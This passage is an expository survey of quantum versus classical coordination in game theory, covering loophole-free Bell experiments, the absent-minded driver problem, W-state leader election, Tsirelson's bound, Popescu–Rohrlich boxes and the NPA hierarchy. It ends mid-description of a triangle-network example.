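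The detection loophole arises when an experiment ignores rounds in which a particle goes undetected. Classical players could exploit this in the CHSH game. Before each round, they draw a shared random guess of Alice's input. Alice answers 0 if the guess is right and stays silent if it is wrong, while Bob always answers as though it were right. If the referee ignores the rounds in which Alice is silent, they win all the others.

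*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports the first experiment to close both loopholes at once. The team used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart, and a separate signal indicated when the electrons were entangled. They completed 245 rounds in 220 hours and won 196, or 80%. They calculated a probability of at most 0.039 that a classical system would do this well.

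Two other groups soon closed both loopholes with photons, over 185 and 60 metres, according to Physics Today's *Three groups close the loopholes in tests of Bell's theorem* (2016). They could run thousands of rounds per second. For the 185-metre experiment, *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues, 2015) reports a p-value of $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for its strongest result, after allowing for some predictability in the inputs.

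Later groups closed both loopholes with other systems. Rosenfeld, Burchardt and colleagues (2016), in *Event-Ready Bell Test Using Entangled Atoms Simultaneously Closing Detection and Locality Loopholes*, used single atoms. Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, used superconducting circuits at the ends of a 30-metre refrigerated link. The table also includes *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (Vijayadharan, Bolaños and colleagues, 2026), a photon experiment that closed the locality loophole but not the detection loophole.

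| Entangled systems | Year | Distance | S | Equivalent CHSH win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons in diamond | 2015 | 1,280 m | 2.42 ± 0.20 | 80% |
| Single atoms | 2016 | 398 m | 2.221 ± 0.033 | 78% |
| Superconducting circuits | 2023 | 30 m | 2.0747 ± 0.0033 | 76% |
| Photons, detection loophole open | 2026 | 49 m | 2.583 ± 0.002 | 82% of detected pairs |

These results are strong evidence that the correlations are real, although Hensen and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can rule out every classical explanation. No one can prove when a random input first existed, so something could in principle have fixed the inputs and the particles' behaviour together beforehand.

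An advantage can be statistically clear but of little use to a team. The superconducting circuits beat the classical limit, with a probability below $10^{-108}$ that a classical system would do as well, but they gained less than one extra win per hundred rounds. The photon experiment has the highest $S$ in the table, but a team has to act even when its photons are lost. With this state and these measurements, Vijayadharan and colleagues put the detection efficiency needed to close the loophole at 82.8%, which is beyond current technology in their system. A team using their apparatus would therefore not beat the classical limit if every round counted.

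Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Loophole-free test of local realism via Hardy's violation*, tested the type of correlation that Brandenburger and La Mura use in their four-set problem. The two measuring stations were 93 and 90 metres from the photon source and detected about 82% of the photons. Over six hours and 4.32 billion rounds, the result exceeded the classical limit by more than five standard deviations.

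Their figures also show how much the team's payoff depends on good equipment. Suppose Ann and Bob use this apparatus and treat a lost photon as Up at sets 1 and 3 and as Down at sets 2 and 4. The outcome that pays $m$ then has a probability of about 0.32% at its pair of sets, compared with 9% in the ideal case. The probabilities of the three outcomes that cost $M$, which should all be zero, add up to about 0.28%. The team's expected payoff is therefore positive only if $M$ is less than about $1.17m$.

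Distance is another obstacle. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, entangled two atoms through 100 kilometres of optical fibre. The resulting state had a fidelity of about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match to the intended state. But the fibre was wound on spools and both atoms were in the same laboratory, so the experiment did not close the locality loophole or test agents 100 kilometres apart.

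## What if the agents are identical, or one agent forgets where it is?

Coin tosses never raise a team's expected payoff in a Kuhn tree, where no path passes through the same information set twice. They can help a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next, because he may face the same information set twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call him the absent-minded driver. He plans his trip home before setting out. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). He cannot turn back, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit.

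The two distracted cooks have the same decision tree, provided that the task ends if the first cook leaves the frittata alone.

### Why two coins help and one does not

A fixed plan prescribes the same move at both exits, so it can never get the driver home. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Suppose instead that he tosses a coin at each exit and continues with probability $p$. He gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, so his expected payoff is

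$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

A fair coin earns 5/4. The best coin continues with probability 2/3 and earns 4/3.

In a Kuhn tree, where no play meets an information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each information set, so randomising gains nothing. If a player can meet an information set twice, the expected payoff can contain products of its probabilities, such as $p(1-p)$, and the best $p$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1. In any tree of this kind, randomising is strictly better for some choice of payoffs, such as 1 for an outcome that requires two different moves at the same information set and 0 for every other outcome. John Isbell discovered this effect in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general result.

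The tosses must be separate. If the driver sees the same coin at both exits, or two coins that always agree, he makes the same move at both. His expected payoff is then an average of 0 and 1, so he can do no better than always continuing.

### What the driver believes at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because a plan that is best when the driver chooses it at the bar can seem wrong when he reaches an exit. Suppose he has decided always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving now seems to be worth 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan.

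The best coin raises a similar problem. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. So when he is at an exit, the probability that it is the first one is $1/(1+\tfrac23) = 0.6$. If he assumes that any new rule he adopts will also apply at a later exit, he will want to lower his probability of continuing to 1/3.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that the driver controls only his move at the exit where he is. If he keeps the other exit's probability at 2/3, leaving now is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth

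$$0.6\left(\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1\right) + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6,$$

so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept this as a plausible reading of the problem but not as the only one. The disagreement does not affect the value of 4/3 for a plan made at the bar.

### Signals that always disagree

Cabello and Calsamiglia (2005), in *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem*, give the driver two qubits in the singlet state, $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|01\rangle - |10\rangle)$. He places one at each exit before the trip. When he reaches an exit, he measures its qubit in the standard basis, continues if the result is 0 and leaves if it is 1. Both results are equally likely at each exit, and the two qubits always give different results. He therefore leaves at the first exit half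 the time, for a payoff of 0, and at the second exit, which leads home, the other half, for a payoff of 4. His expected payoff is 2.

Brandenburger and La Mura show that two classical coins can do the same. The coins always land on opposite sides, and each is equally likely to land heads. If the driver continues on heads and leaves on tails, he again earns 2.

Signals like these are exchangeable, which means that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

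$$P(s_1 = a,\; s_2 = b) = P(s_1 = b,\; s_2 = a).$$

Tosses of two identical coins are exchangeable if they are independent, and also if they always agree. Exchangeability requires only that swapping the signals leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the signals can be correlated to any degree that preserves this symmetry.

| Signals at the two exits | Driver's best expected payoff |
|---|---|
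| Always agree | 1 |
| Independent | 4/3 |
| Always disagree | 2 |

No exchangeable pair can earn more than 2. Cabello and Calsamiglia's proof starts by requiring each device, taken alone, to have the same probabilities at both exits, so "continue, then leave" must be as likely as "leave, then continue". Every permitted device is then a mixture of three: one that always gives "continue" (worth 1), one that always gives "leave" (worth 0), and one that gives opposite results in random order (worth 2). The best mixture uses only the third. The argument uses only probabilities, so the limit is the same for classical and quantum devices.

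Entanglement can still beat exchangeable classical signals in other trees where a player meets an information set twice. Brandenburger and La Mura build one by joining the driver's tree to their problem with four information sets. The extra gain comes from the four-set problem, not the driver's tree, because the driver makes the same measurement at every exit.

### Could the driver find out which coin is which?

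Cabello and Calsamiglia reject classical devices that give different results at the two exits. Their driver forgets only which exits he has passed, and he may know everything else about the universe. If someone places a "continue" coin at one exit and a "leave" coin at the other, a driver who knows which coin is where could work out his location from the result he sees. If a computer generated the two results from a seed, he could do the same if he had the seed.

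The singlet is a pure state, which in quantum mechanics is the most complete description a system can have, so it has no such hidden arrangement. Before the measurement, nobody can know which qubit will give 0, however much they know about the rest of the world.

Cabello and Calsamiglia apply the same standard to a single coin. In classical physics, the coin's initial state and how the driver tosses it fix the outcome, so he could in principle arrange the result beforehand. They therefore use a qubit even for the strategy that earns 4/3. By this standard, a driver with only classical equipment cannot randomise and earns 1.

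The payoff, though, requires only that the driver does not actually know the order. A friend could write "continue" on one note and "leave" on another, seal and shuffle them, and put one at each exit without looking. The driver would earn 2. Game theorists normally specify what a player knows, without requiring that the rest be impossible to find out. The singlet would improve secrecy if the driver might cheat by looking up the order or the friend might keep a record, but it would not raise the payoff above what an honest driver gets from the notes.

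The singlet also fails a strict reading of Cabello and Calsamiglia's rules. The driver may not do any experiment at an exit if the result, combined with his other knowledge, gives him information about which exit he is at. Before the trip, both qubits have the same probability of giving each result. But the driver reaches the second exit only if he got "continue" at the first, and the second qubit is then certain to give "leave". So whenever he gets "continue", he knows he is at the first exit.

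This is unavoidable for any strategy that earns more than 4/3. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver continues at the first exit, and $r$ the probability that he continues at the second if he gets there. His expected payoff is

$$p\,\big[4(1-r) + r\big] = p\,(4 - 3r).$$

If the signals carry no information about his location, they have the same probabilities at both exits when he arrives. He follows the same rule at both, so $r = p$. The payoff is then $4p - 3p^2$, which is at most 4/3. The singlet and the shuffled notes earn more because $p = \tfrac12$ but $r = 0$.

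The information also gives the driver a reason to stick to his plan. If he gets "continue", he knows that home is the next exit. If he gets "leave", he is equally likely to be at either exit. Leaving is then worth 2, while continuing is worth 1, because he would end up at the motel from either exit.

The result of the comparison therefore depends on which rule the devices must satisfy:

| Rule | Best without entanglement | Best with entanglement |
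|---|---|---|
| Results give no information about location when the driver arrives | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Each device has the same probabilities before the trip | 2 | 2 |
| As above, and nobody could know the order in advance | 4/3, using quantum coins | 2 |

Entanglement has an advantage only under the last rule, and only because that rule excludes the shuffled notes. Khan's claim about separable states depended on a similar choice of baseline. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper is stricter in one respect, because it does not allow the driver any external device that helps him keep track of what he would otherwise forget. This arguably excludes both the notes and the qubits.

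Kak (2017), in *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux*, also objects that the quantum and classical drivers do not have comparable resources. He argues that a classical rule would do as well if the car kept count of the exits. Under his rule, the driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and at the second with probability 1/2, which makes all three destinations equally likely and earns 5/3 on average. But a driver whose car counts exits can leave at the second one every time and always earn 4. A counter is therefore a much stronger resource than an entangled pair, and the shuffled notes are a fairer comparison.

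### More than two exits

With three exits, it matters whether the devices must only look the same individually or must be fully exchangeable. In Cabello and Calsamiglia's example, the first exit is worth 0, the second is worth $n$ and the third is worth 4. The best entangled state depends on $n$:

| Value of second exit | Possible results at the three exits, equally likely | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
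| $0 < n \le 2$ | 001 or 110 | 2 |
| $2 \le n \le 8$ | 001, 010 or 100 | $(4+n)/3$ |
| $n \ge 8$ | 011 or 100 | $n/2$ |

Here 0 means "continue" and 1 means "leave". The middle row uses a W state, an equal superposition of all the patterns in which exactly one qubit gives 1. The other two rows use versions of the Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state, a superposition of two opposite patterns.

In every row, each qubit taken alone has the same probabilities as the others. But in the first row, the first two results always agree and the third always differs. Swapping the second and third qubits would change the joint distribution, so these signals are not exchangeable, and whoever places the qubits must know which one belongs at the third exit. With fully exchangeable signals, the agents can earn at most $(4+n)/3$. When $n = 1$, this is 5/3, compared with 2 for the GHZ state.

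Classical notes can match all three rows. For the first row, a friend tosses a coin to choose between the patterns 001 and 110 and places the notes accordingly. For the second, the friend shuffles one "leave" note and two "continue" notes.

*Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (Frąckiewicz, 2010) also obtains a payoff of 2 in the original problem, but with a different quantum scheme. The procedure entangles two qubits, the driver applies the same operation to each, and a final joint operation undoes the entangling step before the measurement. This would not work on a real road, because the driver has to decide at the first exit whether to leave, but the result is not available until he has acted on both qubits.

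The final joint operation also removes the usual limits on separated agents. In a related problem with two moves, Frąckiewicz shows that an operation on the first qubit alone can produce any joint distribution of the two outcomes. Without the joint operation, no-signalling would prevent the first move from changing the second outcome's probabilities.

In a version with four exits, leaving at the last one leads home and is worth 20, leaving at any of the first three is worth 0, and never leaving is worth 1. Frąckiewicz finds that the best private coin gives an average payoff of about 2.46 and the quantum scheme gives 5. Placing four shuffled notes at the exits, one at each, with only one marked "leave", also gives 5, because that note is at the last exit a quarter of the time.

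### Two agents with different roles

If two people make the decisions at the two exits, they may not need signals. Gilboa's 1997 paper *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that a decision problem should be formulated so that no path passes through the same information set twice. In his version of the driver's problem, two agents are equally likely to move first, and neither knows whether the other has already moved.

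This game has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. They get 0 if the agent who leaves moves first and 4 if the other does. Their expected payoff is 2, as with the shuffled notes, but here the randomness comes from the order of play. In their replies, Piccione and Rubinstein object that the original driver cannot achieve this. He has only one rule for both exits, whereas two people can agree in advance on who does what.

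The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent leaves with probability 1/3 and the expected payoff is 4/3. *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* (2000) reports an experiment that used Gilboa's version because standard experimental methods cannot make people absent-minded. When the experimenters repeatedly paired participants at random, the results strongly supported the symmetric equilibrium. Strangers have no obvious way to decide which of them should always continue, so they are in much the same position as agents running identical software.

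### Many agents with the same rule

Identical agents often need to do different things, such as search different areas or use different radio channels. They can all hold the same list of actions, drawn beforehand, but no agent knows which entry is its own.

Bugu (2026), in *Hidden-Field Coordination Reveals Payoff-Free Quantum Correlation Structure in Decentralized Coordination*, gives a lower bound on how often such agents coincide. Each agent chooses one of $M$ actions. All agents see the same shared random number $\lambda$ and follow the same rule, which may also use private coins. Given $\lambda$, each agent independently plays action $a$ with probability $p(a|\lambda)$. The probability that two agents choose the same action is therefore

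$$P(a_i = a_j) = \sum_\lambda q(\lambda) \sum_{a=1}^{M} p(a|\lambda)^2 \;\ge\; \frac1M.$$

The inequality holds because the $M$ probabilities $p(a|\lambda)$ average $1/M$. The average of their squares is at least the square of this average, or $1/M^2$, so the squares add up to at least $1/M$. The agents reach this bound only by choosing uniformly at random for every $\lambda$, in which case the shared number is useless.

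The same reasoning applies to the absent-minded driver. If he sees the same number at both exits and tosses private coins, his payoff is an average of values of $4p - 3p^2$, so it cannot exceed 4/3. Coins that always disagree do better because, although they are exchangeable, they are not independent given a common number.

Bugu's agents go below the bound by sharing a W state of $N$ qubits:

$$|W_N\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\big(|10\cdots0\rangle + |01\cdots0\rangle + \cdots + |00\cdots1\rangle\big).$$

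Each agent measures its own qubit in the standard basis. Exactly one agent gets 1, becomes the leader and plays action 1. Every other agent gets 0 and chooses at random from the remaining $M-1$ actions.

A given pair includes the leader with probability $2/N$, and then the two agents never coincide. Otherwise both are followers, and they coincide with probability $1/(M-1)$. The overall probability is

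$$\frac{1 - 2/N}{M-1}.$$

This is below $1/M$ exactly when $N < 2M$. The leader never coincides with another agent, but the followers have one fewer action to choose from, so they coincide with each other more often. As the team grows, the leader is involved in a smaller share of the pairs, while the chance that any two followers coincide stays the same. The two effects cancel at $N = 2M$, and in larger teams the agents would coincide less often if they all chose at random.

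Bugu's simulations use four actions, so the protocol beats the bound for teams of up to seven. In one simulation, agents coincided with probability 0.205, below the bound of 0.25. The agents also face a hidden field, a random pair of unfavourable actions. After measuring its qubit, an agent sometimes gets noisy information about the field and may switch actions. This does not affect the bound, because the field can be treated as part of $\lambda$. It also does not give entanglement the kind of advantage it has in the CHSH game, because the agents' measurements do not depend on the information they receive.

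### Dealing out distinct tokens

A dealer with ordinary notes can reproduce the W-state protocol exactly. The dealer marks one of $N$ notes "leader", shuffles them and gives one to each agent. The agents still follow identical rules. Each plays action 1 if its note is marked and otherwise chooses at random from the other actions.

Notes marked with actions work even better. The dealer writes each action on as nearly equal a number of notes as possible, shuffles them, and each agent plays the action on its note. If there are at least as many actions as agents, no two agents ever coincide. With four actions, the probabilities that a given pair coincides are:

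| Agents | Same rule and same random number, at best | W-state protocol | Shuffled action notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.143 |
| 12 | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The notes stay below $1/M$ for teams of any size, so the limit at $N = 2M$ applies to Bugu's protocol, not to coordination among identical agents in general.

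Bugu's bound holds for classical agents who all receive the same number. With notes, each agent receives its own part of a shared random arrangement, just as each agent in the W-state protocol receives its own qubit. The January 2026 version of the paper explicitly excludes classical role assignments and permutations from its comparison. When they are included, the W state has no quantum advantage in this task.

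Notes break the symmetry between the agents as soon as the dealer hands them out, because one agent then holds the leader's note, whereas a W state remains symmetric until someone measures it. Even the dealer cannot know in advance who will lead with a W state. As with the driver's singlet, this could matter for secrecy, but it does not change the joint behaviour. Agents who distrust the dealer would have to check that they had received a W state, because a dishonest dealer could send a 1 to a chosen agent and 0s to everyone else. Measurements in the standard basis alone would not reveal this if the dealer chose that agent at random each time.

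### Choosing a leader without a dealer

Computer scientists have studied the same problem as leader election, in which identical processors in a network must end up with exactly one leader. *The Computational Power of the W and GHZ states* (D'Hondt and Panangaden, 2006) points out that deterministic processors cannot do this if they all start in the same state and follow the same rule. Two processors can keep tossing private coins until exactly one gets heads. This takes two rounds on average, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees success. Sharing a singlet lets them succeed in one round, and sharing a W state does the same for larger groups.

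D'Hondt and Panangaden acknowledge that sealed envelopes would also work. Their main result is that, among pure states that give each processor one qubit and are symmetric under permutations of the processors, only a W state guarantees a leader. An unentangled pure state would only give the processors private coins, which could all land the same way. Norton (2014), in *W-like states are not Necessary for Totally Correct Quantum Anonymous Leader Election*, later constructed a protocol that elects a leader using a different kind of symmetric state.

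Quantum systems have a clearer advantage when there is no dealer and the processors must break the symmetry themselves by exchanging messages. If the processors know how many of them there are, they can use quantum messages to elect a leader with certainty in an anonymous network of any shape. No classical protocol can guarantee this, even with the same starting information. *Computing on Anonymous Quantum Network* (2010) builds on the quantum result and gives a more efficient method.

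## How far can quantum coordination go?

Without outside inputs, agents who all share one source can produce any joint distribution. With outside inputs, entangled agents can do more than shared randomness allows but less than no-signalling allows. In the CHSH game, for example, the best winning probability is 0.75 with shared randomness, about 0.854 with entanglement and 1 if no-signalling is the only restriction.

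### Tsirelson's bound

Tsirelson's bound says that entangled agents cannot push the CHSH number $S$ above $2\sqrt2$. To prove it, count an answer of 0 as $+1$ and an answer of 1 as $-1$. Alice's measurement for input $x$ then becomes a single matrix $A_x = M_{0|x} - M_{1|x}$, and Bob's becomes $B_y = N_{0|y} - N_{1|y}$. The correlation $E_{xy}$ is the average of $A_x B_y$ in the shared state, so $S$ is the average of

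$$C = A_0B_0 + A_0B_1 + A_1B_0 - A_1B_1.$$

For a measurement in a basis, $A_x^2 = B_y^2 = I$. Any other measurement is equivalent to a basis measurement on a larger system, so nothing is lost by assuming this. Alice's matrices also commute with Bob's, because they act on different systems. Multiplying out the square gives

$$C^2 = 4I - [A_0,A_1]\,[B_0,B_1],$$

where $[P,Q] = PQ - QP$. None of the four matrices can lengthen a vector, so each bracket can at most double a vector's length, and their product can at most quadruple it. The average of $C^2$ is therefore at most 8. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the square, so $S \le \sqrt8 = 2\sqrt2$, which the entangled CHSH strategy reaches.

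If either agent's two measurements commute, one bracket is zero and $S$ cannot exceed 2, which confirms that both agents need incompatible measurements.

### The Popescu–Rohrlich box

In 1994 Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich described a behaviour that would win every round of the CHSH game:

$$p(a,b|x,y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 & \text{if } a \oplus b = x \wedge y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

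Each agent gives either answer with probability 1/2 whatever the other's input, so the behaviour is no-signalling. But it has $S = 4$, so no quantum state and measurements can produce it. Saldi, Karıksız and colleagues (2019), in *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems*, point out that to implement it, agents would have to report their inputs to a mediator, who would then tell them whether to act alike.

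If a device behaves like this box with probability $v$ and otherwise gives both agents independent coin tosses, then $S = 4v$. Shared randomness can reproduce the device up to $v = 0.5$, and entanglement up to $v = 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$.

With binary inputs and actions, the no-signalling set has 24 corners. Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024) explain in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control* that 16 are the deterministic plans and the other 8 are relabelled versions of the Popescu–Rohrlich box. The quantum set contains all mixtures of the 16 plans and lies within the no-signalling set. Deshpande and Kulkarni note that it is convex but not a polytope. Part of its boundary is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes the set.

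Why does quantum theory stop short of the box? One proposed explanation is a principle called information causality, which limits what Bob can learn from a short message. Suppose Alice has two bits, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and may send Bob only one bit. With a Popescu–Rohrlich box, she can enter $x = s_0 \oplus s_1$ and send him $s_0 \oplus a$. Bob enters the index $y$ of the bit he wants and combines his answer with her message:

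$$s_0 \oplus a \oplus b = s_0 \oplus \big((s_0 \oplus s_1) \wedge y\big) = s_y.$$

He can therefore read either of the two bits, although Alice sent only one bit and did not know which he would choose. Information causality rules this out. However, Centeno, Coquet and colleagues note that the principles proposed so far do not single out the quantum set exactly (*Coordination Requires a Common Cause in Quantum Theory*, 2026).

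### How control theorists met the same gap

In 2007 the control theorists Venkat Anantharam and Vivek Borkar considered the conjecture that shared randomness can produce every no-signalling behaviour. They called it natural and then refuted it with an example in which two agents each have two inputs and three actions. Each agent plays 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the inputs determine how Bob's action depends on Alice's:

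| Alice's input | Bob's input | If Alice plays 0, Bob plays | If Alice plays 1, Bob plays | If Alice plays 2, Bob plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

To see why prepared answers fail, suppose Alice answers 0 to input 1. Then Bob must also answer 0 to input 1 (top row), Alice must answer 2 to input 0 (second row), and Bob must answer 0 to input 0 (third row). But the last row requires Bob to answer 1 to input 0. Alice's other two possible answers to input 1 lead to the same kind of contradiction.

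Entangled agents cannot produce this behaviour either. If two measurement results always occur together, projecting the shared state onto either result gives the same vector. If we follow the rows as before, we find that Bob's results 0 and 1 for input 0 would have to give the same vector. This is impossible, because different results of one measurement give perpendicular vectors.

Saldi and colleagues say that physicists had known about the gap between shared randomness and no-signalling long before 2007. For control theorists, though, the counterexample raised a practical problem, because the rules of a decentralised task seemed to allow behaviours that nobody knew how to implement.

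### Does no-signalling mean no communication?

Dhingra and Kulkarni argue that no-signalling is too weak a test of whether agents have communicated. Their example is a no-signalling behaviour that Alice and Bob can produce by sending a message. Before the task, they draw a shared number from 1 to 3:

- If it is 1, Alice plays the opposite of her input and Bob copies his.
- If it is 2, Alice copies her input and Bob plays 0.
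- If it is 3, Alice plays a fair coin toss $a$ and sends Bob both $a$ and her input $x$. Bob plays $a \oplus (x \wedge y)$.

In a third of the rounds, Bob learns Alice's input and uses it. Still, no one can infer that input from his action alone, because her coin toss hides it. Overall, the agents win the CHSH game with probability 5/6, which they could not do with shared randomness alone. They could also produce the same behaviour without contacting each other directly, if a mediator saw both inputs and sent them a suitable random number.

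Dhingra and Kulkarni conclude that no-signalling is a statistical condition, which can hold even if messages pass in individual rounds. They are right that a table of probabilities cannot prove that no messages were sent. Ruling out messages requires knowing something about the mechanism, for example that the agents were too far apart for a signal to arrive in time.

Agents can behave as if they had exchanged messages when they have not. Two people could agree on a coin toss by telephone, but they could also get the same result from a list they drew up the day before. Agents who share entangled systems can do this too. According to *Quantum communication and Bell nonlocality require infinite classical communication to simulate* (de Gois, Santos and Vieira, 2026), two classical bits and unlimited shared randomness are enough to simulate every measurement on a pair of qubits. For a pair of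 three-level systems, 357 bits are enough. For some entangled pairs with four levels each, no finite number of bits can simulate all possible measurements. Neither agent can use these pairs to send information, so the length of the simulating message does not measure real communication.

Explaining entanglement by hidden messages also requires a coincidence. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) cites a proof by Wood and Spekkens that any classical causal model of these correlations must be fine-tuned to keep them no-signalling. In Dhingra and Kulkarni's protocol, for example, the message stays hidden only because Alice's coin in the third case is exactly fair. If it came up 1 with probability 0.6, Bob with input 1 would play 1 with probability 0.6 when her input was 0 and 0.4 when it was 1, so his actions would partly reveal her input.

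Del Santo and Gisin report that, based on experiments with entangled pairs, any hidden messages would have to travel at more than about 10,000 times the speed of light, under certain assumptions about their frame of reference. Experiments on pairs can never rule out a model with a high enough finite speed. But with three or four parties, any finite-speed model must either fail to reproduce some quantum correlations or allow detectable signalling. Nobody has yet carried out the experiment with three or four parties.

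Unlike the entangled CHSH strategy, Dhingra and Kulkarni's behaviour has no quantum realisation. When Bob's input is 1, his answer must always match Alice's if her input is 0 and always differ if her input is 1. By the argument about matching results, Alice's two measurements must then give opposite answers. So if her answer to input 0 matches Bob's answer to input 0 with probability 2/3, her answer to input 1 matches it with probability only 1/3, but the behaviour requires 2/3 in both cases. The behaviour has $S = 8/3 \approx 2.67$, which is below Tsirelson's bound, so satisfying the bound does not guarantee that entangled agents can produce a behaviour.

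Designers of decentralised systems should therefore treat the quantum set as the set of feasible strategies, because agents can physically implement the strategies in it without a mediator or communication.

### Calculating quantum limits for other games

A good quantum strategy for a game gives a lower bound on the game's quantum value. Upper bounds are harder to find because they must hold for entangled systems of every size. In practice, researchers compute them with the NPA hierarchy, a method by Miguel Navascués, Stefano Pironio and Antonio Acín.

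For the CHSH game, start with an arbitrary quantum strategy that uses a pure state $|\psi\rangle$. Applying the agents' matrices to this state gives four vectors of length 1:

$$A_0|\psi\rangle, \quad A_1|\psi\rangle, \quad B_0|\psi\rangle, \quad B_1|\psi\rangle.$$

The inner products of the four vectors $A_0|\psi\rangle$, $A_1|\psi\rangle$, $B_0|\psi\rangle$ and $B_1|\psi\rangle$ form a 4-by-4 table. The inner product of $A_x|\psi\rangle$ and $B_y|\psi\rangle$ is the correlation $E_{xy}$, and these correlations determine the score. The inner product of $A_0|\psi\rangle$ and $A_1|\psi\rangle$ is unknown, because Alice cannot make both measurements in one round. But every table of inner products is positive semidefinite, whatever the size of the quantum system. A computer can therefore use semidefinite programming to find the highest score among all positive semidefinite tables with 1s on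 the diagonal.

The result is an upper bound because some tables might not correspond to any real strategy. Higher levels of the hierarchy add vectors such as $A_0A_1|\psi\rangle$ and $A_0B_0|\psi\rangle$. These impose more conditions, so the bound can fall but not rise, but the tables grow quickly.

For CHSH, the 4-by-4 table already gives $2\sqrt2$. It also gives the exact quantum value of any two-player game in which winning depends only on the inputs and on whether two binary answers match. The value is exact because Tsirelson proved that every choice of unit vectors corresponds to a quantum strategy. Saldi and colleagues point out that this makes the quantum value of these games easier to compute than the classical value.

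Nobody knows the exact quantum maximum for one standard test in which each agent has three inputs and two outputs, although the best known quantum strategy and the best NPA bound agree to about twelve decimal places. No general rule is known for how quickly the bounds improve from one level to the next, so a user cannot tell in advance how many levels will be enough.

No algorithm can estimate the quantum value of every game to within 0.1. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) established this limit in *MIP\*=RE*, a complexity theory paper that linked quantum values to the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for all programs. As *MIPco=coRE* (2025) explains, the 2020 result turns any program into a game whose quantum value is 1 if the program halts and less than ½ if it does not. An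 algorithm that could estimate every game's quantum value to within 0.1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

MIP\* is the class of problems whose answers a referee can check by questioning entangled players. RE is the class of problems for which a computer can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time. The theorem MIP\* = RE means that the two classes are the same.

This also means that the NPA bounds do not always converge to the true quantum value. A computer can search ever larger quantum systems for better strategies, which gives lower bounds that converge to that value. If the NPA bounds always converged to it too, the computer could compute both sets of bounds until they nearly met, and this would be an algorithm of the kind that cannot exist. The NPA bounds converge to the value for a broader model, which requires Alice's operations to commute with Bob's but not to act on a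 separate system. The two models agree in finite dimensions, but the broader one must allow a higher score for some game. *MIPco=coRE* shows that a computer can confirm in finite time that a game's value in the broader model is below a given threshold, but in general cannot confirm that it is at or above the threshold.

The general difficulty of finding a team's best payoff does not follow the order of the resources:

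| Resource | Best chance of winning CHSH | Finding the best payoff in general |
|---|---|---|
| Shared randomness | 0.75 | Possible by checking every plan, but NP-hard |
| Entanglement | 0.854 | No algorithm works for every game |
| Any no-signalling behaviour | 1 | Efficient, by linear programming |

The impossibility result rules out a single algorithm that works for all games, but a particular game may still be solvable. The result also assumes that the players have access to perfect entanglement. *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable* (2021) shows that an algorithm exists if the players share only noisy copies of maximally entangled states.

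### When no source reaches every agent

Entanglement can help agents who have no outside inputs if no single source reaches all of them. The simplest case is the triangle network. Alice, Bob and Charlie each share one source with each of the other two, and the three sources are independent. Suppose the sources send out ordinary random numbers: $r$ to Alice and Bob, $s$ to Bob and Charlie, and $t$ to Charlie and Alice. The joint behaviour is then

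$$p(a,b,c) = \sum_{r,s,t} q_1(r)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(t)\; p_A(a|r,t)\; p_B(b|r,s)\; p_C(c|s,t).$$

The agents can no longer draw $(a,b,c)$ from the target in advance, because nobody can give all three of them parts of the same draw.

Tobias Fritz found the first triangle example in 2012 by embedding a CHSH game in the network. The source Alice shares with Charlie supplies her input, and the source Bob shares with Charlie supplies his. Alice and Bob also share a Bell state. All three announce the inputs they have seen, and Alice and Bob also announce their CHSH answers. Charlie's announcement confirms that each input came from the right source, so neither Alice nor Bob can have known the other's input. To reproduce the results with classical sources, Alice and Bob would have to win the CHSH game more than 75% of the time, which is the classical limit.

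Renou, Bäumer and colleagues (2019), in *Genuine quantum nonlocality in the triangle network*, found an example that does not seem to rely on a hidden CHSH game. Each source sends out a Bell state, so each agent receives two qubits. All three agents make the same joint measurement on their pair, with four possible results:

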